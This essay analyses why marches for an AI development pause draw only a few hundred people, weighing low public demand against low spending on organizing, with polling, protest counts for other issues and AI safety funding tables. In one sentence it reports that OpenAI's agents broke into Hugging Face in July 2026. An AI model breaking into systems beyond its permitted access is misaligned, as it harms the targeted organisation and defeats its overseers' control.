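| 0.01% | 700 | 43% |
| 0.004% | about 300 | nearly all |

If 0.1% of London's adults are willing to march, a march could be more than 20 times as large as one of 300 people. For low demand alone to explain a march of 300, the share would have to be closer to 0.01%, or one adult in 10,000. This is possible, because most people never protest about anything, but it is a strong claim. It would mean that only 700 people in the whole city were willing to march about the risk of human extinction from AI, although about 2.3 million would consider that risk high if Londoners shared Americans' views.

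Organizers could narrow the range by counting how many people they invite. If they told 100,000 Londoners about a march and 300 came, the turnout rate would be 0.3%. Applied to the rest of the city, that rate would mean about 21,000 willing people. The true number would probably be lower, since organizers usually invite the most sympathetic people first. Invitations to the San Francisco march in March 2026 seem to have reached few people beyond the organizers' friends.

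### Whether low salience is a cause or a result

Events in 2026 partly support the objection that AI ranked low because organizers and journalists had done little to draw attention to it. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In September, a researcher named Coxon publicly quit Anthropic over the danger that AI could wipe out humanity, and the jump in salience that Shor measured came soon afterward. The share saying AI was advancing too quickly hardly changed, from 63% in February to 64% in late September, though these numbers come from different pollsters. People seem to have kept roughly the same opinion about AI's speed while caring about it much more, so some of the earlier indifference probably came from how rarely AI's dangers were in the news.

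But a security breach, a resignation and the coverage of both caused that rise, not a paid campaign. In a discussion of polling by The Argument, a political magazine, its data director Lakshya Jain said that AI's dangers stay theoretical for voters until they see the effects in their own lives. Another speaker, Kobe Yank-Jacobs, worried that only a crisis would raise the issue's salience. If he is right, organizers who spend money in quiet times may be able to prepare for a surge of interest but not create one.

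The parties also have little reason to keep AI in the news. Politicians usually prefer to talk about issues that set them apart from their opponents and on which voters trust them. Labow reports that 23% of adults trust Democrats more on AI, 21% trust Republicans more, and 39% trust neither. PauseAI US's bipartisan approach may protect the issue from polarization but also reduce the attention it gets.

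Anyone can blame an issue's low rank on too little organizing, so this objection explains AI's low rank only if some result could count against it. The objection would be weaker if campaigners had spent heavily on raising AI's profile among ordinary people and its rank had not changed.

### The claim that people hide their worry

Some people who worry about AI may keep quiet because they think others would find the worry strange. If many are keeping quiet, a visible protest could have a large effect by showing them that others share their worry. Zvi describes recent events as a "preference cascade", in which each person who speaks openly makes it easier for the next to do so.

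The best evidence comes from inside AI companies. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risks, released interviews with current and former staff about the risk of extinction. According to Zvi, such interviews are usually with former staff, because current staff face cultural pressure to stay quiet and sometimes lack permission to speak. But people at these companies also have salaries and careers to protect, so their silence doesn't prove they think their worry is unpopular.

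There is much less evidence about the general public. Most people tell pollsters that AI is moving too fast, but they might say so in an online survey and never mention it to a neighbor. The September jump in salience looks like a cascade, but people could equally have been reacting to alarming news. A survey could test the claim by asking people for their own view and their guess about everyone else's. The claim would be much more plausible if most supporters of a slowdown guessed that they were in the minority.

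Some people may stay home because they see nothing useful to do. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) quotes Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who fears that self-driving trucks will take his job: "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." One man's remark can't show how common this feeling is. But a poll would count him as worried, and he probably wouldn't go to a march unless an organizer convinced him that it could change something.

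## Issues that worry many people but draw few protesters

The low-demand argument also depends on the mostly true premise that crowds rarely gather over issues that many people worry about but few rank high. But some issues that people do rank high don't draw crowds either, so low priority can't be the only reason protests are small. Health care was Americans' top domestic worry from 2015 to 2020, yet the most common themes of American protests from 2017 on were racism, policing, guns and schools.

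### Choosing the cases

Either explanation can look right, depending on the example. Worry seems to draw crowds reliably in the case of climate change but seems irrelevant to protest in the case of identity theft. A fairer method is to consider only issues that most people say they worry about and for which someone has counted the protests.

Almost any public issue worries many people. Gallup's *Healthcare Reclaims Top Spot Among U.S. Domestic Worries* (2026) covers 16 issues, and more than half of Americans worried at least "a fair amount" about every one. Chapman University's *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 11* (2025) counts only people who were afraid or very afraid, and even by that stricter measure, 14 of its 67 fears reached a majority. Several of those 14, such as the death of a loved one, give people nobody to protest against.

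| Issue | What the pollster asked about | Share worried | Protest record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Russia using them | 53.7% afraid (Chapman) | headcounts at single protests |
| Online privacy | government tracking of personal data | 52.7% afraid (Chapman) | worldwide count of events |
| Health costs | access to health care and its affordability | 61% worry a great deal (Gallup) | American count of events by theme |
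| Government debt | federal spending and the deficit | about half worry a great deal (Gallup) | worldwide count, but of protests against cuts |
| Pandemics | a new pandemic or major epidemic | 45.2% afraid (Chapman) | American count of events about COVID-19 |
| Antibiotic resistance | on neither list | no figure | no count found |

The first four issues qualify. Pandemics fall about five points short of a majority, but they are a useful comparison because they are also a catastrophic risk. Antibiotic resistance doesn't qualify without a poll or a protest count. Few people can remember a march about it, which would support the low-demand argument, but that evidence is anecdotal.

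Issues that worry many people often draw few protesters, but not always. Corrupt officials were the most common fear in Chapman's survey, at 69.1%, and Ortiz and colleagues (2022) found in *World Protests* that corruption was behind 20% of the protests they studied worldwide.

### What the datasets measure

Ortiz and colleagues collected 2,809 protest events in 101 countries between 2006 and 2020, mostly from news reports. They counted each year a protest movement was active as one event, so a year of enormous marches counts the same as a year of small ones. An event could also have several grievances.

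The best source on protests in the United States is the Crowd Counting Consortium, a project led by researchers at Harvard and the University of Connecticut. It has recorded marches, rallies, strikes and similar gatherings since 2017. According to Harvard's Ash Center, it leaves out town halls, teach-ins and panel discussions.

The consortium counts events better than it counts people. The political science site Good Authority notes that in most months at least 30% of the consortium's protests have no crowd estimate. For August 2017, Good Authority (2017) published a tally of 834 events and a conservative estimate of 175,625 to 205,178 participants. That is about 210 to 250 people per event. If 30% of the events had no estimate and were counted as zero, the average for the rest was about 300 to 350.

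An AI march of 300 people is about the size of the average American protest that month, though most protests are smaller than the average because a few very large ones raise it. AI marches look tiny only when compared with the number of people who worry about AI, or with the flagship events of famous movements. The comparison with flagship events is still fair, because the marches in London and San Francisco are the AI movement's flagship events.

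Americans in general are also willing to protest. Waging Nonviolence (2025) reports the consortium's estimate that 2 to 4.8 million people joined the "No Kings" protests against President Trump on one day in June 2025.

### Privacy and nuclear weapons

Among issues that worry many people but draw few protesters, online privacy is the closest to AI. In a 2023 Pew survey of more than 5,000 American adults, 81% were concerned about how companies use their data, according to 9to5Mac (2023). The same research found that 71% worried about how the government uses it, up from 64% in 2019, according to the Living Library's *How Americans View Data Privacy*.

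Yet surveillance was a grievance in only 103 of the protest events that Ortiz and colleagues studied, less than 4%, while environmental and climate justice was a grievance in 359. Many of the 103 followed leaks about American spying, including Edward Snowden's in 2013. People have protested over privacy mostly when someone exposed a specific program.

People who worry about their data can also act alone, for example by deleting an app. Pew Research Center finds that concern is often associated with such steps, though the most concerned people tend to feel especially overwhelmed. Nobody can avoid human extinction by acting alone, so the scarcity of privacy protests may be a poor guide to how many people would protest over AI.

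The Electronic Frontier Foundation and the American Civil Liberties Union both pay staff to work on privacy, but they are best known for lawsuits, lobbying and public education. Their spending therefore doesn't show whether paid organizers could draw more protesters. Low turnout for privacy protests is consistent with both low public demand and little spending on organizing.

People's fears about nuclear weapons are closer to their fears about AI. On 6 August 2025, the 80th anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, activists gathered outside Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, one of two American labs that design nuclear weapons. Livermore Vine (2025) counted about 90 people. Kelley and Yundt (2025), in *Nine people block entrance to Livermore Lab*, estimated around 100. Yundt runs Tri-Valley CAREs, which organized the protest. Even in Hiroshima, the protest that day drew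 only hundreds, according to Euronews' *Hundreds protest nuclear weapons at Hiroshima ceremony* (2025).

If Chapman's figure is right, more than 140 million American adults were afraid that Russia would use nuclear weapons. Yet a gathering for a round-number anniversary at a famous weapons laboratory, an hour's drive from San Francisco, drew fewer people than most of the AI marches in the city. The gathering was a morning commemoration organized by a local group, so its size doesn't show how many people the issue could draw. Protests against nuclear weapons drew enormous crowds in the early 1980s.

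The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) is a nonprofit with paid staff that works on nuclear risks. Its best-known public campaign invites people to share paper cranes, a symbol of peace associated with Hiroshima. NTI's *#CranesForOurFuture Takes Flight August 6-9* (2024) calls this "the world's largest and most visible demonstration of support" for a world without nuclear weapons. NTI worked with the prefectures of Hiroshima and Nagasaki and chose an activity that people can do at home. It may have judged that few people would march, or it may never have wanted a march. The campaign would look the same in either case, and the choices of AI safety funders are hard to interpret for the same reason.

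### Health costs and government debt

Health care is the best evidence for low protest demand, because it draws few protesters even though people care a great deal about it and money for organizing is plentiful. It was the top worry by ten points in Gallup's March 2026 poll. Unions and patient groups campaign on it, and so does AARP, a lobby for older Americans that has tens of millions of members.

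The Crowd Counting Consortium's *Trump-Era Themes in U.S. Protests* sorts more than 60,000 events between 2017 and early 2021 by theme. Coders described what each protest was about, and software then used key words to assign one or more of nearly 35 tags. Racism, policing, guns and education were the most common themes. The article also highlights six other prominent themes, including immigration and COVID-19, but health care is not among them.

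Issues that fewer people fear can also draw many protesters. In Chapman's 2025 survey, 46.2% of people feared high medical bills and 31.3% feared racist attacks or other hate crimes. But the 2020 protests against racism were probably the broadest mobilization in American history, according to the consortium. The comparison is rough because the survey came five years later. Still, surveys of personal fears can miss people who protest out of moral outrage at what happens to others. A man who will never suffer a hate crime may march because he thinks racism is wrong, while someone with a frightening hospital bill may just want to pay it off.

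Two things weaken the health care case. First, when Congress tried to repeal the Affordable Care Act in 2017, many opponents confronted their representatives at town halls, and the consortium doesn't count those confrontations. Second, rich health groups have better access to politicians than a new movement does, so they need crowds less. When the AFL-CIO did want visible supporters for Medicare, it found elderly people willing to come forward.

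Efforts to reduce government debt also have rich backers. The Peter G. Peterson Foundation, set up by the billionaire financier of that name, has warned about American deficits since 2008. It works mostly through research, grants and publicity, and no mass movement has formed around it. As with privacy, this spending is little evidence of what organizers would have achieved with the same money.

Protests over public finances have usually opposed the measures meant to reduce debt, not the debt itself. Ortiz and colleagues found that protests intensified after 2010, as governments cut spending, and that more than half of the events they studied involved economic justice or opposition to austerity. A growing deficit draws fewer protesters because it harms nobody in particular this year, whereas a pension cut has obvious victims who can blame a minister.

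The Tea Party is the big exception. Its rallies against federal spending and taxes drew large crowds in 2009 and 2010, soon after Democrats won the White House. Gallup finds that people worry more about national problems when the other party holds the presidency, which probably increased turnout. Worry about AI is spread across both parties, so a pause campaign can't count on the same partisan anger.

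### Pandemics

COVID-19 led to many protests, many of them against measures to control the disease. The Crowd Counting Consortium's *Monthly Review* (2021) lists more than 250 events linked to COVID-19 in February 2021, including protests for and against reopening schools and businesses. The Consortium also reports that a later wave of protests against public health measures was larger than the protests against closures at the start of the pandemic.

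Some of these protesters demanded safer workplaces rather than fewer precautions, but both groups were responding to rules or dangers they faced that week. Preparing for a pandemic that hasn't started is much more like preventing a disaster from future AI, but neither dataset counts protests about it separately. The datasets also don't show whether organizers tried to bring people out and failed, or never tried. If governments did pause AI development, the COVID-19 protests suggest that some of the largest crowds might come from people who lost something because of the pause.

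### The ACTA protests

In early 2012, tens of thousands of Europeans protested in freezing weather against the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement, a technical treaty meant to strengthen the enforcement of copyright and other intellectual property rights. Opponents feared that it would make internet providers police their customers and lead to censorship.

The protests started in Central Europe. In late January thousands of people marched in all of Poland's major cities, IPS (2012) reports. The Polish government had signed the ACTA treaty and parliament was about to ratify it. By 5 February Prime Minister Donald Tusk had put ratification on hold, according to *Polish protests force U-turn on ACTA* (Horten, 2012).

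On 11 February people protested in an estimated 200 European cities, according to EDRi's *European Anti-ACTA protests of 11 February* (2012). EDRi is an association of digital rights groups that opposed the treaty, and it gave the highest count for Germany:

| Source | Germany, 11 February 2012 |
|---|---|
| Benton Institute's *Protests erupt across Europe against web piracy treaty* | more than 25,000 |
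| DW's *Defending Internet freedom* (2012) | 41,000 |
| EDRi | 100,000 |

The total is uncertain by a factor of four, but DW and EDRi both report 16,000 people in Munich, which is 40 times the highest count for any march for an AI pause.

On the same day, only about 500 people protested in London, 300 in Brussels and 250 in Amsterdam. These crowds were close in size to the bigger AI marches, even though the same treaty, ACTA, drew a large crowd in Munich. If ACTA's opponents had been active only in London, the treaty would look like another digital issue that draws few protesters.

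Most of this took little money. EDRi says that people organized the German demonstrations online without central direction, and that most participants were very young and had never protested before. But existing groups helped them. In Austria, digital rights activists, former Pirate Party members and the hacker network Anonymous worked to get the story covered outside the technology pages. A Czech group translated a guide to calling members of parliament. The Christian Science Monitor's *Europe's Internet revolt* notes that internet users had also just watched a fight over two American copyright bills, SOPA and PIPA, which were on hold by the time of the European protests. ACTA's opponents could reach millions of people who already understood the issue almost for free.

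They were also trying to stop a treaty that already had a name and a text, and any government could refuse to sign or ratify it. PauseAI's supporters want governments to negotiate a new treaty, and no parliament has set a date to vote on one. That makes it much harder to explain why a march this Saturday, rather than next year, could make a difference.

Protests shrank where governments backed down. Only several hundred people protested in Warsaw on 11 February, after Tusk had given way. Germany postponed signing the day before its big protests, and two weeks later the largest German demonstration, in Munich, had about 2,000 people, according to DW's *Property and piracy* (2012). Meanwhile, some 15,000 people marched on the Danish parliament, according to Horten's *Ned med acta!* (2012). Germans had probably not come to like the treaty in those two weeks, but protesting against it seemed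 less urgent, so demand for protest fell much faster than opinion could have changed.

Protests can be large even when no decision is pending. The school climate strikes drew huge crowds while demanding action that many governments had no plans to take.

### How much a small protest proves

Since most widespread worries produce little protest, small AI marches need no special explanation. For the same reason, they are weak evidence about which explanation is right. Suppose that someone starts out thinking low demand and untapped demand are equally likely. Suppose also that protests would be small 95% of the time if demand were low, and 85% of the time if demand were high but nobody had organized it. After seeing small protests, the chance that demand is low should rise only slightly:

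0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.85) = 53%

These percentages are invented, but the answer stays close to 50% whenever small protests are about equally likely under both explanations, and the issues that worry many people but draw few protesters suggest that they are. Health care moves the odds somewhat further toward low demand, because its advocates had both money and members. The privacy, nuclear and debt groups also had money, but they seem to have spent little of it on getting people to protest.

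The ACTA protests show how misleading a quiet period can be. EDRi writes that the German protests took politicians and the media completely by surprise, and a count of marches against ACTA a few months earlier would have found very few. Climate protest in the United States has also been quiet most of the time. The Crowd Counting Consortium's *It's the Climate Change, Stupid!* finds that most environmental protest between 2017 and early 2021 took place in a handful of months, or really days. Every peak day was part of a national or global climate campaign. Americans presumably worried about the climate at other times too, but far fewer marched when no campaign had asked them to.

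## How much AI safety money and staff goes to public organizing

The low-investment argument starts from the premise that AI safety institutions have spent little on campaigns that ask people to march, and the budgets strongly support this. PauseAI and PauseAI US together spend about $500,000 a year, while the main AI safety funders gave away about a thousand times as much in 2025. Even including advertising, media work and election spending, probably only 2% or 3% of AI safety money goes to reaching the public.

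### What the protest groups spend

PauseAI says it spent less than $600,000 between its founding in 2023 and mid-2026, or about $200,000 a year, on work in more than 15 countries. The total doesn't include PauseAI US, which raises its own money, and it may leave out some of what the national groups raise. PauseAI France, for example, has more than a hundred paying members and its own payroll.

The average also doesn't reflect recent growth. PauseAI was mostly a volunteer network, with two contractors at one point, until it changed its leadership in December 2025 and hired an executive team. It now needs at least $300,000 a year to keep that team.

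PauseAI US is about the same size. When Elmore was raising money for 2025, she budgeted just under $300,000 for the year: $260,000 for salaries, about $24,000 for operating costs such as software and insurance, and $7,500 to $15,000 for events. The events money had to cover a protest every quarter and at least two lobbying events. Even if all of it had gone to the protests, each would have cost no more than $3,750 plus staff time.

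The Future of Life Institute's *PauseAI US* (2026) announces a $200,000 grant to the group for public awareness and community engagement. The institute is a nonprofit that works on the risks of powerful technologies. The grant would cover about two thirds of Elmore's yearly budget, so one funder's decision can greatly affect how many people she can employ.

Neither PauseAI nor PauseAI US spends all its money on protest, so counting both budgets in full overstates their spending on it. In early 2026 PauseAI held a conference at the European Parliament, trained about eighty people from fifteen countries in organizing, and built a tool that lets people email their representatives in under a minute. PauseAI US says it has held 194 meetings with lawmakers.

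Several smaller groups also organize the public. *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* (Gates, 2026) collected descriptions of them in November 2026. The groups wrote most of these descriptions themselves, and nobody independently checked them. Gates thinks grassroots groups have been "very underfunded" compared with the rest of AI safety, both as charities and as advocacy nonprofits, which American law allows to lobby more freely than charities. Gates founded one such group, Humans in Control, which trains volunteers and forms local teams in several American states. A founder knows the work firsthand but is also likely to think it deserves more money.

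If Humans in Control, Stop AI, Stop the AI Race, Pull the Plug and the other small groups together spend another $1 million a year, spending on grassroots organizing would total $1.5 million a year. The $1 million is a guess, and probably too high for 2025, since Trazzi had not yet started Stop the AI Race.

### What AI safety funders give

Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest AI safety funder. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Longview Philanthropy mainly advises wealthy donors, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gives away money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI.

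The table gives estimates for their work on AI safety alone:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | 70 |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | 13 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | 8 |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million | 8 |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | 2 |
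| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million | 2 |
| Five smaller funders | $19 million | $43 million | 6 |
| Total | $554 million | about $1.8 billion | 109 |

These are best guesses from public information. The Coefficient figure for 2025 includes only published grants, and the Longview figure for 2026 assumes that the second half of the year matches the first. Some money appears twice because one funder gave it to another to distribute, but the table leaves out the Future of Life Institute, governments, and the safety teams inside AI companies. The totals could easily be off by a fifth, but a share as small as 0.1% would stay tiny even if they were off by half.

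Single grants to research groups are much larger than protest groups' budgets. The nonprofit Redwood Research runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient (Stan, 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*), which is 60 times what the protest group PauseAI spent in three years. Kairos, which helps people start careers in AI safety, announced in September 2026 that it had raised $50 million.

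Coefficient's largest AI safety grant went to a research organization that began with very little. In 2023, Manifund, a platform that lets individuals give away other donors' money, gave $143,000 to help start Timaeus, less than PauseAI spends in a year. Timaeus later merged with another group, Resolution, and the merger led to a $160 million grant, more than 45 times the largest yearly budget PauseAI has requested. Small research groups can grow into very large ones on AI safety money, but no protest group has done anything similar.

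Fortune (2025) reports a larger, much-quoted estimate by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies tech culture, that a few donors had put more than $1 billion into studying or reducing existential risk from AI. In a later map, she puts the total at $2.9 billion, but this mixes past grants, transfers between organizations and projections of future giving. Dividing one year of PauseAI's spending by a total like that would understate its share.

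Weiss-Blatt's $1 billion includes money for studying AI risk, such as research on the inner workings of neural networks, so not all of it was spent on alarming the public, let alone on organizing protests. This weakens the argument of David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser at the time, who used her research to claim that the public's distrust of AI was manufactured. If he were right, rich donors would have paid for a great deal of public concern and got hardly any protest, which would count against the low-investment explanation.

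### The narrow and broad shares

The calculation is simple:

share = yearly spending on organizing ÷ yearly giving by AI safety funders

Coefficient gave at least $150 million for technical safety research in 2025. PauseAI's $200,000 a year is about 0.13% of that amount. This is a first estimate, and the share would fall if it counted money from all the main funders and rise if it included other organizing groups.

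The narrow definition counts only groups that organize members of the public. The broad definition also counts advertising, media work and election campaigns. PauseAI's account of how movements work supports leaving ControlAI out of the narrow definition. In that account, ControlAI briefs politicians and drafts policy, while PauseAI builds the constituency that makes politicians act.

Elections have attracted far more money than protest. Public First Action is an advocacy nonprofit that supports AI safeguards and passes money to super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on campaign ads. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* reports that Anthropic gave the group $20 million on the condition that none of this money influence federal elections. Anonymous donors gave at least another $5.5 million, which went to super PACs. The largest named individual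 donor to the super PACs, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley, gave $500,000, nearly as much as PauseAI spent in three years.

This election spending was partly a response to Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes AI regulation and started with more than $100 million. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the AI safety PACs had become a major funding force and Leading the Future was struggling. The $25.5 million that Public First Action had raised by April is therefore a low estimate of AI safety election spending in 2026.

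Media campaigns can reach huge audiences for little money. In October 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit best known for research and public statements on AI risk, supported a campaign by video creators with more than 300 million subscribers in total, though many people presumably follow more than one. The creators called for an international slowdown and asked viewers to sign a statement. The center also ran a songwriting contest with $25,000 in prizes. This work may well change opinions, but signing a statement at home is very different from joining a local group that meets monthly.

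The table below uses $3 million for grassroots groups in 2026, double the 2025 figure, to allow for growth. It also uses an assumed $20 million a year for ControlAI and media campaigns combined. In the last two rows, the total also includes the added spending.

| What counts as organizing | Spending | Total giving | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI alone, 2025 | $0.2 million | $554 million | 0.04% |
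| PauseAI and PauseAI US, 2025 | $0.5 million | $554 million | 0.09% |
| All grassroots groups, 2025 | $1.5 million | $554 million | 0.27% |
| All grassroots groups, 2026 | $3 million | $1,793 million | 0.17% |
| Public First Action added | $28.5 million | $1,819 million | 1.6% |
| ControlAI and media campaigns added | $48.5 million | $1,839 million | 2.6% |

The $20 million is an assumption, but the conclusion hardly depends on it, because ControlAI and all the media campaigns would have to spend about $170 million a year for the broad share to reach 10%.

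The definition matters much more, since the broad share in 2026 is about 15 times the narrow one. Nearly all of the difference is money for reaching people as voters, viewers or constituents. The narrow share is the better measure for explaining why marches are small, because someone who sees a campaign ad usually doesn't learn when the next march is or meet anyone who is going.

Even the narrow share slightly overstates how much funders chose to give, because some of the groups' money came from members and small donors. Grassroots organizing also seems to have missed out on most of the field's growth. AI safety giving was on course to more than triple between 2025 and 2026, so grassroots groups would have had to more than triple their budgets to keep the same share.

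Organizing's tiny share of AI safety funding doesn't prove that funders neglected it, because research costs more. Research groups pay for computing power and for staff whom AI companies would hire at very high salaries, while a march needs a route, some signs and people with time to make phone calls. A sensible funder might spend 50 times as much on research and still give protest groups everything they could use. Comparing what the groups received with what they asked for is more informative. The main funders could easily have afforded the largest yearly budget PauseAI has proposed, $3.5 million, which is 0.6% of what they gave in 2025 and 0.2% of what they were expected to give in 2026.

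That partly supports the argument's second premise, that funders had the money and chose to put it elsewhere, but it doesn't show whether they had good reasons. Manifund says everyone expects a lot of new money from people at Anthropic and OpenAI but that there is "a lack of good opportunities" for spending it, while Gates says grassroots groups urgently need money. Both can be true if donors don't consider protest groups good opportunities.

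Stan reports that Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. If a tenth of that went to AI safety, and PauseAI and PauseAI US kept their combined 0.09% share of safety funding, they would receive another $3.6 million a year, slightly more than PauseAI's largest proposed budget.

Chen (2026), the founder of Manifund, writes in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* that Anthropic had gone public by late November. But he also asks how much AI safety funding would survive if AI companies lost most of their value, since he suspects that Moskovitz and Tallinn have a lot invested in AI. A pause could well cause such a loss. Groups campaigning for a pause would depend on fortunes that their success might shrink, although they would also need the money less if they succeeded.

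### Paid staff

Organizing accounts for a larger share of the field's staff than of its money because organizers earn much less than researchers. PauseAI has a chief executive, directors of organizing and communications, and several organizers for individual countries. PauseAI US's salary budget would pay for three or four people. Together the two organizations probably had ten to fifteen paid staff in mid-2026.

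By contrast, the funders in the table above employ 109 people to work on AI safety, at least seven for every person PauseAI or PauseAI US pays to organize the public. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, has around forty staff and is only one of many research groups.

Roughly one in a hundred paid AI safety workers organizes the public. If every $250,000 given in 2025 paid for one worker, funders supported about 2,200 people, and ten to fifteen organizers would be 0.5% to 0.7% of them. If half the money went to computing, offices and future years, the number of workers falls to 1,100 and the share rises to 0.9% to 1.4%. The number of organizers rose somewhat in the fall of 2026, when the new group Irreplaceable was paying organizers $2,000 a week with money from undisclosed donors, according to Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an 'anti AI' campaign*.

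Volunteers do part of the protest groups' work, some of them full time. PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, worked for the organization full time without pay for two years, mostly building the French group. In Germany, a full-time volunteer supports the local groups, traveling to new cities to help run the first event and making sure each group survives if its leader leaves. Volunteers like these make the protest groups stronger than you would expect from their budgets.

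Relying on volunteers also makes a group fragile. PauseAI says that in its early years, local groups sometimes ended because one or two people got busy or moved away. Joseph Miller was doing a PhD at Oxford while he led PauseAI UK, according to Transformer. A paid organizer might have kept PauseAI UK's February 2025 protest from shrinking, but that is only one small protest.

Local groups also vary a lot in size and activity, so the number of groups is a poor guide to how many people they could bring to a march. PauseAI US says it has founded more than 50 groups in 25 states with a small staff. Its April rally at the Capitol drew close to 100 people, or about two per group. That doesn't show the groups are tiny, since many members presumably couldn't travel to Washington on a Monday.

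### Whether money is what limits PauseAI

PauseAI says that a lack of money, rather than a lack of demand, clearly limits its growth. About 200 people apply to volunteer every month, and the network as a whole gets newcomers faster than it can take them in, although some national groups have enough capacity. If this is right, PauseAI has the idle volunteers that the low-investment explanation predicts.

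The claim is plausible for a team this small. If each applicant needs two hours of someone's time for a call, an introduction to a local group and a first task, that comes to 400 hours a month, or full-time work for two and a half people. PauseAI would need to assign a large part of its staff to welcoming volunteers, and those people would have no time to plan protests.

But even if PauseAI took in all of these applicants, its marches might not grow much. Two hundred a month is 2,400 a year, or 160 in each country if spread evenly over 15 countries. If all 160 came to a march that would otherwise draw 300 people, it would grow to 460. For marches to reach thousands, the new volunteers would have to recruit many other people. PauseAI's plan depends on this, since it wants each organizer to train others so that its growth doesn't depend on how many staff it can hire. There are people to start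 with, but we can't tell from the number of applicants whether they would succeed in recruiting anyone else.

PauseAI was also asking for money when it made the claim. Filling in an online form takes a few minutes, and some of the 200 applicants would probably never reply to a message. The number of applicants still waiting after a month, and the number of those who later came to an event, would be much better evidence than the number of applications.

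PauseAI has proposed three budgets:

- $300,000 a year would keep the executive team and pay for two training conferences.
- $1 million would add an operations director, a policy director, a fundraising director and two regional organizers. It would also pay for new groups, including the first ones in Asia.
- $3.5 million would pay for five regional organizers instead of two, lobbying staff in places like Britain and the European Union, a content team and PauseAI's first paid campaigns. Money for local and national groups would grow roughly tenfold.

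Only two of the five new posts in the $1 million budget are for organizers. Hiring a policy director may be useful, but it won't bring more people to a march. A growing organization also needs managers and fundraisers, so its turnout might grow more slowly than its budget. But national groups do much of the organizing in PauseAI's model, and their funding grows fastest in the largest budget.

Fournes is more than 80% confident that ten times the resources would let PauseAI build a large and effective movement in less than two years. Ten times its average spending is $2 million a year, which falls between the second and third budgets. PauseAI has never had close to that amount, so its record can't confirm or refute his prediction. PauseAI did more in the months after it hired staff, running its first campaign across twelve national groups and holding its largest march, but it acknowledges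 that volunteers and national groups had planned most of this before the new staff arrived.

In mid-2026 PauseAI warned that it would run out of money in October. Its French and British groups still held their protests in November, but they could have done so even if the central team had found no new donors, because the national groups run most of their own work and some have their own money. The warning may have done some harm. One supporter asked how PauseAI was telling its volunteers about the shortage, since people who give up their evenings to organize a local group want to know whether the central team will still exist in six months.

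A large grant in late 2026 would not have had much effect on the November marches. Gates points out that moving money takes time, turning it into results takes more time, and grassroots work is slow anyway. A new organizer has to find volunteers, train them and wait for them to bring their friends. If funders gave PauseAI its full $3.5 million tomorrow, a small march the following month would be very weak evidence that the money had been wasted.

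## Why most AI safety funders preferred insider work, and whether protest backfires

The low spending on organizing was largely a choice. The biggest AI safety funder turned down the idea of a pause campaign in 2023, according to the campaigner, though two other funders gave her group money. People who preferred insider work had real reasons, but some of these also count against insider work. They feared that protest would turn people against AI safety. Good evidence supports that fear for roadblocks and violence, but very little supports it for lawful marches.

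### What the largest funder has said

Holly Elmore says that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) told her in 2023 that it would not explore a pause, as a policy or as a cause to campaign for. The Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund have both supported PauseAI US since. So there was a group to fund, and funders who considered it made different decisions. This supports the second premise of the low-investment argument, that funders had the money and put it elsewhere. The support is weaker for 2023, when the PauseAI groups were only months old and a funder could reasonably have waited.

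Open Philanthropy does not seem to have published its reasons for that decision. The nearest thing is a personal statement in *lukeprog's quick takes* by Luke Muehlhauser, who works on its AI policy grants. He thinks superintelligence built under anything like current conditions would probably kill or disempower everyone. He wants people who believe this to say so "loudly and repeatedly", because he thinks a lack of political will is the greatest barrier to reducing the risk.

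His argument so far resembles PauseAI's, but he adds that public argument can achieve only so much while the evidence is unclear and AI has caused few deaths. He writes that most concrete progress has come from "dozens of people toiling away mostly behind-the-scenes for years". His examples include government AI safety institutes, a draft European code of practice, the companies' own safety policies and export controls on chips.

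That record is weaker evidence against organizing than it looks. If donors pay for policy work and almost nobody pays for organizing, most results will come from policy work even if a dollar spent on organizing would have done as much. Insider gains have also been fragile. Transformer notes that the Trump administration rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, and that the European Union was set to weaken and delay parts of its AI Act.

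Muehlhauser has also written that his team had millions of dollars available for right-of-center groups working on AI policy, but after years of searching had found only a few that met its standard. He was not talking about protest groups, but if his team judged them the same way, the low spending on them reflects a view about the quality of the groups rather than a view that protest is useless.

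### Why insiders stayed inside

Many people in AI safety thought that a few experts could do more than a crowd, and that publicity might even be dangerous. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026), they feared that public attention would set off a race to build superintelligence. They had some grounds for this, since the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence*, which warned about the dangers of superintelligence, helped motivate the founding of OpenAI. But this is a reason to keep quiet before a race starts, and companies were already racing by the time PauseAI held its first protest.

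Skeptics of PauseAI also point to nuclear strategy, where analysts at the RAND Corporation had a lot of influence without any crowds, and to environmentalists, who fought nuclear power although it produces little carbon. Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK answers that people made careful arguments about pandemics long before COVID-19, and governments did little about them. PauseAI tells a similar story about Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, who agreed with the group at its Brussels conference but asked it for more public support. An expert can convince a politician without giving her any reason to spend political capital. (Asking for public support is also a polite way to do nothing, so Bricmont's remark is modest evidence.)

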